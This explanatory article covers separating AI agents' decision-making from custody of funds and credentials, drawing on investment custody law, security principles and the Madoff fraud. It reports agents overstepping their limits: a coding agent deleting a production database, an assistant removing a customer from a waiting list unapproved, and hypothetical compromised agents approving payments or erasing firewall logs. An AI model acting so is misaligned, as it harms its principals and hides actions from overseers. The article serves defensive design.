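# Separating an AI agent's power to decide from control of money, credentials and computing power

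## What does it mean to separate deciding from holding?

Separating deciding from holding means that one party chooses how to use someone else's property, while another party keeps the property and carries out those choices. The arrangement is most familiar in investment. A pension fund hires an investment manager to pick shares, but a bank holds the shares and the cash. The manager studies companies, decides to sell one holding and buy another, and sends instructions to the bank. The bank delivers the old shares, pays for the new ones and records both movements. The manager never holds the money. At the end of 2025, BNY and State Street, the two largest banks in this business, each had more than $58 trillion of client assets under custody or administration.

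A company might let an AI agent, a program built on an AI model, order its supplies. The agent reads the stock levels, compares suppliers and decides to buy forty boxes of gloves from one of them. It cannot access the company's bank account, so it sends the order to a payment service that the company controls and the agent does not. The service pays the supplier if the order follows rules the company wrote.

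Both cases have the same four roles. The principal (the pension fund, whose trustees answer to its members, or the company) is the person or organisation that owns the resource and that the others act for. The decider (the manager or the AI agent) has decision authority, which is the right to choose how to use the resource within a mandate. A mandate is the set of written or coded limits on the instructions the decider may give. The custodian (the bank or the payment service) carries out instructions and has custody, meaning that it holds the resource or has the power to obtain possession of it. Under this definition, a manager who keeps no client money in the office but can withdraw it with a signature also has custody.

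The outside checker is an auditor or the company's own accounts staff. The checker works from an independent statement, a record of holdings and movements that reaches the principal without passing through the decider. The checker compares this statement with the decider's separately kept records to find differences, a process called reconciliation. If the decider also holds the resource, which is called self-custody, the checker may have nothing to compare the decider's records with.

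Separating deciding from holding stops the decision-maker from taking the money, provided that no other route to it exists, but it doesn't prevent bad decisions. A manager without custody can still buy terrible shares, and the supply agent can still order gloves that nobody needs. Custody law specifies how to keep managers and client assets apart, but the principal has to build the barrier for an AI agent.

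### What a credential gives an AI agent

NIST, the US standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to take discretionary actions (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). NIST says such agents can now work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and shop for goods.

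A language model by itself only produces text. When the text names a tool and the details of an action, such as the amount and recipient of a supplier payment, the scaffolding turns it into a request and sends it to a service that can perform the action. To verify that the request is legitimate, the service usually checks a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on the system. The service has no access to the company's instructions to the agent, so it cannot distinguish an order the company wanted from one that resulted from a misreading or a forged email.

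Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), compared stored information to diamonds in a vault, where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of the diamonds. They described protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who checks only whether something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. An agent that holds a key therefore has all the power the key gives, whatever its instructions say. Telling the agent to use the key only to buy gloves may make other uses less likely, but the key still works for them.

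In April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to run their business. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS explains that it had created a token to add and remove web domains at its hosting provider, Railway. The token also authorised every other operation in Railway's programming interface, including deleting storage volumes. PocketOS says it did not know this and would never have stored the token if it had. The last available backup was three months old. Railway's servers enforced the token's actual permissions, not the purpose PocketOS had in mind.

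The same kind of harm can occur on a much smaller scale. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved that step, and the assistant could not reverse it.

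If an agent holds a key, somebody else can steal or borrow it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote, warns that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations protect them badly, share them among several agents or never change them. The agencies also describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, then alters contracts and approves payments. These actions set off no alarms and look legitimate in the logs because they carry the trusted agent's identity. Security engineers call this pattern, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful program to act for them, a "confused deputy".

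### Limits, approval and possession

People who want to restrain an AI agent can limit what it may decide, require approval of its decisions, or deny it possession of resources such as money, credentials and computing power. These measures are easy to confuse, and a company that has adopted one may believe it has adopted all three.

Limiting decisions means giving the agent a mandate, such as buying cleaning supplies and gloves from approved suppliers for up to $500 an order. How well the limit works depends on whether it is enforced outside the agent. FINOS's *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, a set of controls for financial firms, says that a policy that exists only in the agent's prompt "is guidance, not enforcement". A spending cap, by contrast, limits how much the agent may move in one transaction or period, and the payment service enforces it outside the agent, so the agent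 cannot get past the cap by ignoring it.

Approval puts a person or another program between a decision and its effect. An attentive approver can catch a foolish order that satisfies every written limit, which a cap cannot do. But requiring approval does not determine who holds the money. An agent told to ask before paying can still pay without asking if it has the company's card number.

Denying an agent possession of money means keeping the card number from it, so that it can only ask a payment service to make a payment. This doesn't make the agent's requests any better. If the payment service pays whatever the agent requests, the agent can still spend the company's money freely, even though the service is nominally the custodian. Custody therefore also needs a mandate, and something other than the agent has to refuse requests that fall outside it.

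A small experiment shows how much depends on the position of that refusal. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, start from the principle that an AI system's choice of a payment should not in itself confer the authority to make it. They wrote 48 fixed test cases across treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. In 36 of them someone tries to push through a transaction that nobody has properly authorised, for instance by swapping the recipient, exceeding the permitted amount, relying on an expired mandate or reusing an old authorisation. They ran the cases through three designs:

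- Where the agent could reach the payment mechanism directly, all 36 attacks succeeded.
- Where the software that coordinated the agent made the common checks itself, 20 succeeded.
- Where a separate control program had to issue a single-use token for the exact transaction, and the payment mechanism verified that token, none succeeded.

All three designs let through the eight legitimate transactions, so the strictest one did not succeed by refusing everything. But the test used no live AI model, and Gong and colleagues say that rates of exactly zero or one are expected when a mechanism is either mandatory or missing. Their result is good evidence that the design does what its logic implies. It does not estimate how often real agents would try such things, or how well the control program would resist a direct attack.

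### Older principles behind the pattern

Accountants know the idea as segregation of duties, the rule that no one person may start, approve, carry out and record the same transaction. In its *Federal Internal Control Standards* for federal agencies, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tells managers to consider separating "authority, custody, and accounting of operations". Those are the jobs of the decider, the custodian and the bookkeeper. A thief usually has to hide the theft as well as commit it, so if someone else keeps the records, the thief needs an accomplice. GAO concedes that the rule cannot prevent all collusion between employees.

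Under the same standards, managers are to consider preventive controls, which stop an unwanted event, before detective controls, which discover it afterwards. Withholding the card number is a preventive control, and an independent statement is a detective one. A detective control helps only if someone responds quickly enough to limit the damage. A monthly statement is a reasonable defence against a clerk who skims a little each week, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the damage took nine seconds.

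Records are useless as a check on a party that can rewrite them. In another hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives an agent write access to every file so that the agent can install updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' rule into computer security in a 1987 paper that compared military with commercial policy. *Commercial Security*, from the University of Cambridge, summarizes their argument that most businesses care more about whether their data are correct than about whether the data stay secret. A stock list describes real stock, which someone can count, and a ledger describes real money. To keep such records accurate,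 they proposed separation of duty, which means that no single person carries out a whole sequence of functions. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a meeting held that October in response to the paper, which aimed to lay the groundwork for a model of information integrity. The same point largely applies to the supply agent. An agent with access to the stock list can falsify the entry for gloves but cannot put gloves on the shelf, so a person who counts the boxes will find the difference.

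Some of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protecting information bear directly on custody. Separation of privilege means that a lock needs two keys, which the designer can give to different people, programs or organisations so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. If Railway had issued a token that could only manage domains, the database would have survived even if the PocketOS agent had misread its task just as badly.

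Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running. For money, this means that no payment can bypass the check. If the supply agent can find the company's card number in an old email, the cap at the payment service no longer protects the account. Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. The Australian guidance describes this failure in a customer-support agent that keeps relying on stored permissions after an attacker has taken over one of its components.

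The 1975 paper also describes something close to a custodian, which it calls a "protected subsystem". This is a collection of programs and data in which only those programs can touch the data directly, and everyone else has to call them at fixed entry points. The owner can program any rule at the entry, such as requiring two users to agree before a file is changed. The payment service in the supply example is a protected subsystem that holds a bank balance. According to the paper, its principles serve best as warnings, and a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

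### The four steps of a decision

Economists came to a similar division while asking a different question. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to know why so many organisations survive in which the people who take the important decisions do not bear most of the resulting gains and losses. They broke the decision process into four steps:

- initiation, the generation of proposals for using resources;
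- ratification, the choice of which proposals to carry out;
- implementation, the execution of the ratified decisions;
- monitoring, the measurement of the deciders' performance and the delivery of rewards.

They grouped initiation with implementation as "decision management", and ratification with monitoring as "decision control". They hypothesised that organisations of this kind survive partly because they have different people manage and control the same decision. They found this pattern in large corporations, big professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits. They also noted that auditors apply it to clerks, so that whoever sends out the bills should not receive or record the payments.

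Fama and Jensen thought separation was not always worth its cost. In a small firm where one or two people have the relevant knowledge, it can be cheaper to let them manage and control decisions, and to make them the owners so that they bear the losses from their mistakes. That alternative is hard to apply to an AI agent, which loses nothing when it makes a bad purchase. An agent also has no salary or career at stake, so monitoring has to lead to other consequences, such as a narrower mandate or the withdrawal of access.

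The steps fit the two examples as follows.

| Step | Pension fund | Supply-ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The manager proposes selling one share and buying another. | The agent picks a supplier, an item and a quantity. |
| Ratification | The trustees approve the mandate in advance; within it, the manager settles each trade. | The company sets the mandate in advance; the payment service tests each order against it, and a person approves the large ones. |
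| Implementation | The manager places the trade; the bank pays and takes delivery of the shares. | The agent sends the order; the payment service pays the supplier. |
| Monitoring | The trustees and their auditor compare the bank's statement with the manager's report. | Accounts staff compare the payment service's statement with the agent's orders and the goods that arrived. |

Custody changes the implementation row. Fama and Jensen observed that organisations typically give initiation and implementation to the same people. A custodian splits implementation in two, so that the decider gives the instruction and somebody else moves the asset. Ratification can stay largely unchanged. The trustees do not approve individual trades, and the bank typically checks that an instruction is genuine, not whether the shares are a good buy. The company in the example is stricter with its agent, and has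 some reason to be, since a program can send many orders before anyone reads a statement.

Monitoring is the step a company is most likely to hand back to the agent by accident. Matching invoices to payments is dull, repetitive work, the kind people like to give to an AI agent. If the company gives it to the agent that placed the orders, the payment service still holds the money. But the agent is checking its own purchases, like a billing clerk who also records the receipts.

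## How does custody law keep investment managers away from client assets?

Custody law specifies who may hold client assets, who reports on them and who checks the reports. It leaves the choice of investments largely to the manager and the client. The American version grew out of scandals at the investment trusts of the 1920s and 1930s, companies that pooled savers' money and invested it in securities. Those securities were paper certificates, and anyone who controlled a trust could usually get at them and sell them or pledge them for a loan.

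In 1935 Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to study these trusts. It found that insiders had sold their own unwanted securities to a trust or borrowed its money. Some groups bought control of a trust and paid for it from the trust's own portfolio. In December 1937 one group took control of Insuranshares Corporation of Delaware, which owned little besides marketable securities, and stripped it of most of them. A federal court in Pennsylvania later held the sellers of the controlling stake liable because they had ignored signs of the buyers' intentions.

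Congress responded with the Investment Company Act of 1940. Section 17(f) requires a managed fund to place its securities with a bank or a stock exchange member firm, or to keep them itself under SEC rules. The rule for funds that keep their own securities is a version of Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock. The fund must keep the certificates in a bank's vault, and its board may give at most five people access. Two of them must go in together, and one must be an officer of the fund. An independent accountant must count the securities at least three times a year, at least twice without warning.

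Section 17(f) alone would have stopped only some of the abuses. A bank that holds a fund's securities cannot stop the fund from overpaying an insider for bad bonds, because the fund itself decides what to buy. So Congress also passed section 17(a), which bans most deals between a fund and its insiders. A similar gap remains when an AI agent has no access to the money but can choose whom to buy from.

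### The rule for investment advisers

Many pension funds and wealthy individuals hire a manager directly instead of joining a fund. Under US law, such a manager is an investment adviser, and rule 206(4)-2, known as the custody rule, governs its access to client money and securities. The SEC adopted the rule in 1962 and last updated it in 2009, according to Gensler (2023), then the SEC's chair, in *Statement on Proposed Rules Regarding Investment Adviser Custody*. Crenshaw (2023), a fellow commissioner, wrote in *Statement on Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets Proposal* that the rule's original aim was to protect client assets from the adviser's own financial troubles, including insolvency.

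An adviser has custody if it holds client funds or securities, directly or indirectly, or has any authority to obtain possession of them. The definition includes three situations:

- The adviser physically possesses client funds or securities. An adviser that receives them by accident avoids custody by returning them to the sender within three business days.
- The adviser may withdraw client assets by instructing the custodian, for instance under a general power of attorney.
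- The adviser, or someone on its staff, has a role that carries legal ownership or access, such as trustee of a client's trust or general partner of a private fund.

The power to withdraw is the part of the custody definition most relevant to AI agents, because SEC staff apply it to passwords. An adviser who logs in to a client's online account with the client's username and password has custody if the login permits withdrawals or transfers to an account in another name. This is true even if the adviser promises to use the login only for trading.

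In 2017 the staff warned about "inadvertent custody". A client's contract with the adviser may forbid withdrawals, while the client's separate contract with the custodian, which the adviser may never have seen, requires the custodian to follow any instruction from the adviser. The staff thought that such an adviser may well have custody. Similarly, PocketOS's Railway token authorised far more than the company knew. The staff suggested that the adviser write to the custodian to limit the adviser's own authority, and that the client and the custodian both consent in writing.

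Some clients want their adviser to be able to send money to a third party, such as a school or a landlord. The staff treat this as custody too, but since 2017 they have not insisted on a surprise examination if the client controls the destination. The client names the recipient in a signed instruction to the custodian, the custodian verifies the instruction, and the adviser has no power to change the recipient. The adviser then decides only when to pay and how much.

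An adviser with custody must in most cases keep the assets with a "qualified custodian". Banks, registered broker-dealers and registered futures brokers qualify, and so do some foreign institutions that keep customers' assets apart from their own. The custodian holds the assets either in a separate account under the client's name or in an account that contains only the assets of the adviser's clients. The other main protections are as follows:

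- **Direct statements.** The custodian sends each client a statement at least every quarter. The adviser must have good reason to believe that it does.
- **A surprise examination.** Once a year an independent accountant verifies the client assets, on a date that the accountant chooses and varies from year to year. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must tell the SEC within one business day.
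- **A control report.** If the adviser or an affiliate is itself the qualified custodian, a second set of checks applies. An accountant gives an opinion on whether the custodian's internal controls are well designed and work in practice. The accountant must also verify that someone reconciles the custodian's records with those of an unrelated custodian, such as a central securities depository.

The reconciliation in the control report is especially useful because a depository outside the adviser's corporate group has no reason to confirm securities that do not exist. An affiliate's statement comes from within that group, so it is not fully independent.

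### What the 2009 amendments changed

The SEC strengthened the rule after a run of fraud cases, the largest of them Bernard Madoff's. When it announced the changes, the SEC (2010) listed several smaller cases. The sole owner of one advisory firm allegedly took more than $400,000 from a client's account over nearly a year to pay personal expenses. The co-founder of another allegedly stole more than $6 million. Both allegedly falsified the statements clients received.

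Before the amendments, an adviser could send statements to clients itself if an accountant made a surprise visit at least once a year. The SEC abolished this option. A few commenters objected that some clients preferred to keep their affairs private from the custodian. The SEC answered that a contract could restrict the custodian's use of the information, and that the benefits of having the custodian send statements directly to clients far outweighed the loss of privacy.

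Advisers must also make "due inquiry" into whether the custodian sends clients their statements. An adviser can do this by receiving a copy of what the custodian sent the client. Checking that statements are available on the custodian's website isn't enough, because it doesn't establish that any client received one. If an adviser also sends its own statements, its notice to clients about a new account must urge them to compare those statements with the custodian's.

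The amendments extended the surprise examination from advisers who sent their own statements to advisers with custody more generally. The SEC received more than 1,300 letters about its plans, around 1,100 of them form letters or close copies from smaller firms. Most commenters wanted to exempt advisers who had custody only because they could deduct their fees from client accounts, and the SEC agreed. It also exempted private funds that send investors audited accounts each year.

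The SEC estimated that the new control report would cost an average of $250,000 a year, and that a surprise examination would cost about $10,000 for a small adviser, $20,000 for a medium-sized one and $125,000 for a large one. An adviser that uses an unrelated custodian does not need the control report. The SEC said it wanted to encourage independent custodians, and it did so by allowing self-custody but making it expensive.

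Except for the requirement to use a qualified custodian, all these checks are detective controls in GAO's sense. A thief with the power to withdraw client assets can still take them, and may have months before the next statement or examination. The SEC conceded that no rules would prevent every fraud, but it expected the amendments to deter some thefts and expose others sooner, when clients had lost less.

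### One share purchase, from order to settlement

A manager who can only trade has much less power than one who can also withdraw assets, even though both give orders about the same account. Suppose a pension fund's manager decides to buy 10,000 shares at $50 each.

1. The manager sends an order to a broker, who buys the shares on an exchange. The fund now owes the broker $500,000, and the broker owes the fund 10,000 shares.
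2. The manager assigns the purchase to the pension fund's account. The broker sends a confirmation with the security, quantity and price, and the manager or the custodian bank affirms that the details are correct, usually the same evening.
3. The manager instructs the bank to accept 10,000 shares from the broker in exchange for $500,000. The bank checks that the instruction comes from someone the fund has authorised and that it matches the broker's side of the trade.
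4. On the next business day, the Depository Trust Company, the central US depository for shares, moves the shares from the broker's account to the bank's account and charges the bank $500,000. The bank adds the shares to the pension fund's holdings and takes the cash from its balance.
5. The bank enters both movements in its records, from which it prepares the fund's next statement.

The exchange in the fourth step is called delivery versus payment. The depository links the two transfers so that neither side hands over its asset without receiving the other side's. The manager's instruction moved $500,000 out of the fund's account only in exchange for $500,000 worth of shares. When the manager sells, the shares go out and cash comes back to the same account. The manager cannot use this type of instruction to send the fund's cash to itself.

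A pension fund that gives its manager only trading authority withholds the powers the manager would need to take the money, such as the right to order a wire transfer or to deliver shares "free of payment" (for nothing in return). For this reason the SEC has long held that authority to instruct a broker or custodian to carry out trades is not in itself custody, and the letter its staff recommended in 2017 limits the adviser to delivery versus payment.

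The mechanism guarantees that both sides of a trade deliver what they agreed to, but not that the price is fair. If the manager uses the fund's money to pay an accomplice $500,000 for a rarely traded bond worth $300,000, the bond arrives on time but the fund loses $200,000. Such a trade would be hard to arrange with shares in a large listed company, because anyone can look up their price. The protection therefore depends partly on what the mandate lets the manager buy.

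Some assets do not settle this way. A buyer of a private loan or a building may pay before receiving good title, and a crypto transfer can be final before the other side has done anything. Ordinary shopping has the same weakness, since the payment service in the supply example pays $500 first and the gloves arrive days later or not at all.

### How much the holder has to check

The US bank in the share purchase generally has no duty to ask whether the purchase is wise. Other legal systems and other branches of US law impose stricter or looser duties on whoever holds the assets.

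European fund law sets them higher. Under the Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive of 2011, and a 2014 reform of the rules for retail funds known as UCITS, a fund must have a depositary, usually a bank. The manager may not take the role itself. Losses at European funds that had passed their investors' money to Madoff helped to persuade legislators to tighten the depositary's duties, of which there are three:

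- **Safekeeping.** The depositary holds the fund's securities. For assets that it cannot hold, such as buildings or stakes in private companies, it verifies that the fund owns them and keeps a record.
- **Cash monitoring.** The depositary must know about every cash account the fund uses. It reconciles the movements and looks for significant payments that don't fit the fund's normal business.
- **Oversight.** The depositary checks that the manager values the fund, and issues and redeems its units, according to the law and the fund's own rules. It must carry out the manager's instructions unless they conflict with either.

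If a depositary loses securities in its custody, it must return identical ones, or their value, without undue delay. It avoids this liability only by proving that the loss came from an external event beyond its reasonable control, whose consequences were unavoidable despite every reasonable effort. Handing the securities to another custodian does not normally end the liability, and a depositary for a retail fund cannot contract out of it. For other failures, such as careless cash monitoring, the depositary is liable if it was negligent or intentionally broke its duties. It never has to compensate investors merely because the manager made bad investments.

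These rules put the depositary's own money at risk, which gives it a reason to investigate the custodians it uses in other countries. They also make the service more expensive. How well the duty to refuse instructions works depends on how precisely the fund's rules are written. The depositary can check an order against a rule that caps a single company's shares at 10% of the fund, but a rule requiring the manager to invest prudently is much harder to apply.

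Directed trusts, which many US states allow, put the holder near the other extreme. The person who creates the trust gives investment decisions to a "trust director", perhaps a family adviser, and leaves the assets with a "directed trustee", typically a trust company. The Uniform Directed Trust Act of 2017, a model law for the states drafted by the Uniform Law Commission, requires the trustee to take reasonable steps to follow the director's instructions. The trustee is not liable for doing so, unless following them would amount to wilful misconduct by the trustee. It has no duty to monitor the director or to tell the beneficiaries that it would have acted differently. A few states, including South Dakota and Nevada, adopted statutes that omit even the exception for wilful misconduct.

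A reasonable argument for asking so little of the trustee is that the creator of the trust chose the director to make these decisions, and a trustee that could be sued over them would second-guess each one and charge for the risk. Beneficiaries can still sue the director, who has the same duties of loyalty and care under the model law as a trustee in that position would have. But they lose a second check on the director's decisions, and a lawsuit may recover nothing if the director has spent the money.

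That defence of directed trusts does not apply to AI agents, because it depends on a director who can be sued and has something to lose. The depositary is the better model for a company's payment service, if the company can write rules precise enough for the service to test.

### When the holder fails

Moving assets from the manager to a custodian protects the client if the manager goes bankrupt, but exposes the client to the risk that the custodian fails. Lawyers deal with this risk through segregation. The custodian records client assets separately from its own, so its creditors have no claim on the clients' securities if it fails.

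Cash is harder to protect because money in an ordinary bank account is legally a loan to the bank. If the bank fails, the depositor joins the other creditors for any amount that deposit insurance doesn't cover. UK rules for investment firms avoid this by requiring firms to hold client money on trust, in accounts separate from their own.

Lehman Brothers International (Europe), the American bank's main London company, tested those rules when it entered insolvency proceedings on 15 September 2008. The rules allowed it to receive client money into its own accounts and transfer the right amount into segregated accounts on the next business day. For years it had failed to identify much of the money it should have segregated, particularly money belonging to other Lehman companies. When it collapsed, it had set aside about $2.16 billion for clients, of which roughly $1 billion was on deposit with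 a German Lehman bank that also failed.

In February 2012, all five judges of the UK Supreme Court agreed that the trust began as soon as the firm received a client's money, even if the money went into the firm's own account first. They also held, by three to two, that every client whose money the firm should have segregated could share in the pool, and that the pool included any client money the administrators could still identify in the firm's own accounts.

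The majority reasoned that the rules existed to protect all clients. Clients usually can't see whether the firm has moved their money to the right account, so it would be odd for their protection to depend on that. The dissenting judges objected that the ruling took value from clients whose money the firm had properly set aside and gave it to clients whose money it had not. Both positions have merit, because no way of dividing the pool could replace the money missing from it. Clients waited more than three years to learn who was entitled to a share.

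A legal right to segregation protects clients less than actual segregation does. Lehman's clients had the right as soon as their money arrived, but the firm itself calculated how much to set aside and left many of them out of the calculation.

### The 2023 proposal and its withdrawal

In February 2023 the SEC (2023) voted four to one to propose replacing the custody rule with a broader "safeguarding" rule. Congress had given the SEC wider powers over custody in 2010, in response to the financial crisis and Madoff's fraud, and SEC chair Gary Gensler wanted to use them to stop advisers from misusing or losing investors' assets.

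The proposal would have extended the rule to almost all client assets, including property, loans, derivatives and any crypto assets that might not count as funds or securities. It would also have required advisers to obtain written agreements and assurances from custodians. According to Katten's *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule*, the proposal stated that discretionary trading authority, the power to trade without asking the client each time, would bring an adviser under the rule.

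The SEC's treatment of trading authority would have ended the old distinction between trading and withdrawing. To soften the change, the SEC would have exempted an adviser from surprise examinations if its only power was to instruct the client's custodian in delivery-versus-payment trades and a qualified custodian held the assets.

The advisers' trade body, the Investment Adviser Association, objected strongly to what it called a "dramatic expansion of the concept of custody". It also argued that the written agreements would make advisers enforce duties that custodians, which have their own regulators, owe mainly to their customers. Commissioner Peirce (2023), also a critic of the proposal, expected small advisers to struggle with the requirements and foresaw significant difficulties with discretionary trading, whether or not it settled by delivery versus payment.

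Crypto assets caused a separate dispute. Commissioner Uyeda (2023) described a "no-win" position in which advisers could keep crypto at a bank, but bank regulators were warning banks about the business. Uyeda (2025) later said that many advisers had responded to the SEC's broad reading of the existing rule by putting all client crypto with qualified custodians, and had given up investments incompatible with that arrangement.

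The advisers had the better argument about delivery versus payment. An adviser limited to such trades cannot send client money to itself, and the SEC nearly conceded this in its proposed exception. The SEC's concern was stronger for trades that settle in other ways, because an asset can leave the account before anything comes back. A narrower rule might have applied only to those trades.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 without adopting it, so any further rule change would need a new proposal. Later that year, SEC staff issued a letter that made it easier for state-chartered trust companies to hold crypto for advisers and funds. Akin Gump's *SEC Allows State-Chartered Trust Companies to Serve as Crypto Custodians* calls the letter a significant departure from the agency's previous position.

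### The proposal of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the SEC proposed new custody rules for advisers and regulated funds. The proposal reversed the direction the SEC took on trading authority in 2023. It would let advisers trade client assets at their own discretion without triggering the heavier custody requirements, according to Shaw (2026) in *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*.

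The more radical part of the SEC's proposal would let advisers hold some crypto assets themselves. Anyone who has a crypto asset's private key, a secret number, can transfer the asset, and nobody can normally reverse the transfer, so holding the key amounts to custody. "Self-custody" often means that owners keep their own keys, but Commissioner Peirce clarified that in this proposal the adviser keeps the client's key. *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) reports her remark and the SEC's main reason for the change, which is that qualified custodians may take many months to support a newly created asset. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the proposal would give advisers "a compliant pathway where none existed before", as quoted in Asset Servicing Times' *US SEC proposes amendments for custody of cryptoassets rules*.

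The fullest account of the conditions comes from an opinion blog whose author owns bitcoin, Bureaucracy Times' *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (2026). An adviser would have to:

- determine in writing, at the start and every quarter, that no qualified custodian is available for the asset;
- document its expertise;
- have two people authorise every transaction;
- keep each client's assets at blockchain addresses that it uses for nobody else;
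- obtain an internal control report from an outside accountant;
- send clients quarterly statements that identify their addresses and encourage them to check the balance on the blockchain.

Unlike the older statements, the last condition lets a client check a balance without relying on the adviser or a custodian, because the blockchain is a public record that the adviser cannot rewrite. But the check reveals a theft only after it has happened, and the client cannot undo the transfer.

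Requiring two people to approve a transaction resembles the vault rule for funds under the 1940 Act. Two-person approval stops a single dishonest employee but is much weaker against dishonest owners of the firm, since both people work for the adviser. The adviser also judges for itself whether an outside custodian is available, although Bureaucracy Times notes that the SEC accepts that qualified custodians carry a lower risk of theft.

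The SEC considered and rejected a design in which the adviser and the client would each hold a share of the key, so that neither could move the asset alone. The proposal instead bars the adviser from sharing key material with anyone outside the firm, including the client. The SEC accepted that a split key would reduce unauthorised transfers, but argued that a client who lost a share could lose the asset for good, that clients may protect their shares less carefully than a regulated adviser would, and that waiting for client approval could cause an active trader to miss opportunities.

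Bureaucracy Times objects that missed trades harm the adviser's strategy, not the safety of the client's coins. That is true, but clients hire the adviser for the strategy, so they would bear much of the cost. The risk of losing a share is a more serious objection to the simple version of the design. An adviser could reduce that risk by having an independent party hold a third share, with any two of the three enough to move the asset.

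A written agreement with each client would protect the crypto if the adviser became insolvent. The agreement would treat the crypto as a financial asset under Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law that governs securities held through intermediaries. According to the SEC, the crypto would then not belong to the adviser and would generally be out of reach of the adviser's creditors. The agreement would not bring back coins that a dishonest adviser had transferred.

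Before the SEC published the proposal, three financial trade associations warned it that self-custody by advisers would threaten both client assets and market stability unless advisers faced the same legal safeguards as existing custodians. FindKnowDo's *Associations Press SEC on Crypto Custody Safeguards* quotes their letter. Existing custodians have a commercial interest in keeping advisers out of the business, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. An adviser who holds the keys can both choose a transaction and carry it out, and Congress and the SEC had spent decades trying to separate those powers or at least make combining them costly.

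The SEC estimated that the whole proposal would cost about $4.06 billion over ten years at a 3% discount rate, or $3.45 billion at 7%, according to Bureaucracy Times. The benefits it could quantify came to about $1.5 million and $1.3 million, respectively. The SEC said it could not quantify the main benefit, which is access to crypto for investors who use advisers and funds. Adviser self-custody was the largest cost, at about $434,000 per adviser per year. The figures therefore don't show whether the proposal is worthwhile, but they do suggest that replacing an outside custodian with internal controls is expensive.

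As of 5 December 2026, the proposal was not law, and the custody rule that the SEC amended in 2009 was still in force. The SEC is taking comments until 7 December, according to PolicyRisk's *Investment Advisers Get Rule Extension for Secure Client Funds*, and can then adopt, change or abandon the proposal.

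## What happened where one party both decided and held the assets?

At Bernard Madoff's advisory business, the crypto exchange FTX and the Singapore office of Barings Bank, the same people decided what to do with money, moved it and kept the records. Madoff stole from his clients, and FTX let an affiliated trading firm spend its customers' deposits. At Barings, a trader hid losses from his employer but took none of the money for himself.

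### Madoff's advisory business

Madoff claimed to make investment decisions for his clients. He told them that he would buy a basket of large American shares, limit the risk with options, and move the money into government bills whenever he left the market. In *United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff* (2009), the transcript of his guilty plea in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, he admitted that he never made these investments. He put the money in a bank account and used it to pay any client who asked for a withdrawal. This was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with the deposits of later ones.

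Madoff's firm was both adviser and broker, and it told the SEC that it had custody of its clients' securities, but there were none. From 1986 onwards, virtually all of the clients' cash flowed through accounts at JPMorgan Chase, according to Courthouse News' *USA Hits Madoff Jackpot; JPMorgan Chase Loses*. An outside bank protects clients only if it holds the money for them, but these accounts belonged to Madoff's firm, so the bank took its instructions from him and sent its statements to him.

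The firm also wrote the records, and it mailed clients confirmations and statements for trades that had never happened. Madoff told the court that clients could not have discovered this by reading them. He wired money between New York and London to make it look like he was trading in Europe, and he charged clients a commission of four cents a share on the imaginary purchases. Prosecutors said that at times the firm could not have operated without cash from the scheme. The firm's outside auditor, who ran a tiny practice in a New York suburb, later pleaded guilty to fraud.

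Accounts differ on when Madoff's scheme began. Madoff said it started in the early 1990s, while prosecutors said it started no later than the 1980s. ABC7 New York's *Ex-Madoff trader pleads guilty in plea deal in NYC* reports that one of his former traders admitted to creating fake, backdated trades from the early 1970s. It puts the loss at $19.5 billion of invested money. The clients' last statements showed nearly $65 billion, most of it fictitious profit.

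The clients have recovered an unusually large share of what they paid in. In February 2026 the court-appointed trustee began a payment that brought the total repaid to nearly $15.38 billion, according to SIPC (2026), the body that compensates customers of failed US brokers. Each client with an approved claim has received about 73% of it, plus an advance of up to $500,000. A separate Justice Department fund has paid victims more than $4.3 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Madoff Victim Fund Makes Final Distribution, With 94% of Fraud Losses Recovered*. These recoveries took 17 years of lawsuits and settlements, many of them with investors who had withdrawn more than they put in.

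The financial crisis of 2008, rather than any control, exposed Madoff's fraud. Clients asked for about $7 billion back, he could not pay, and he confessed to his sons. The FBI arrested him on 11 December.

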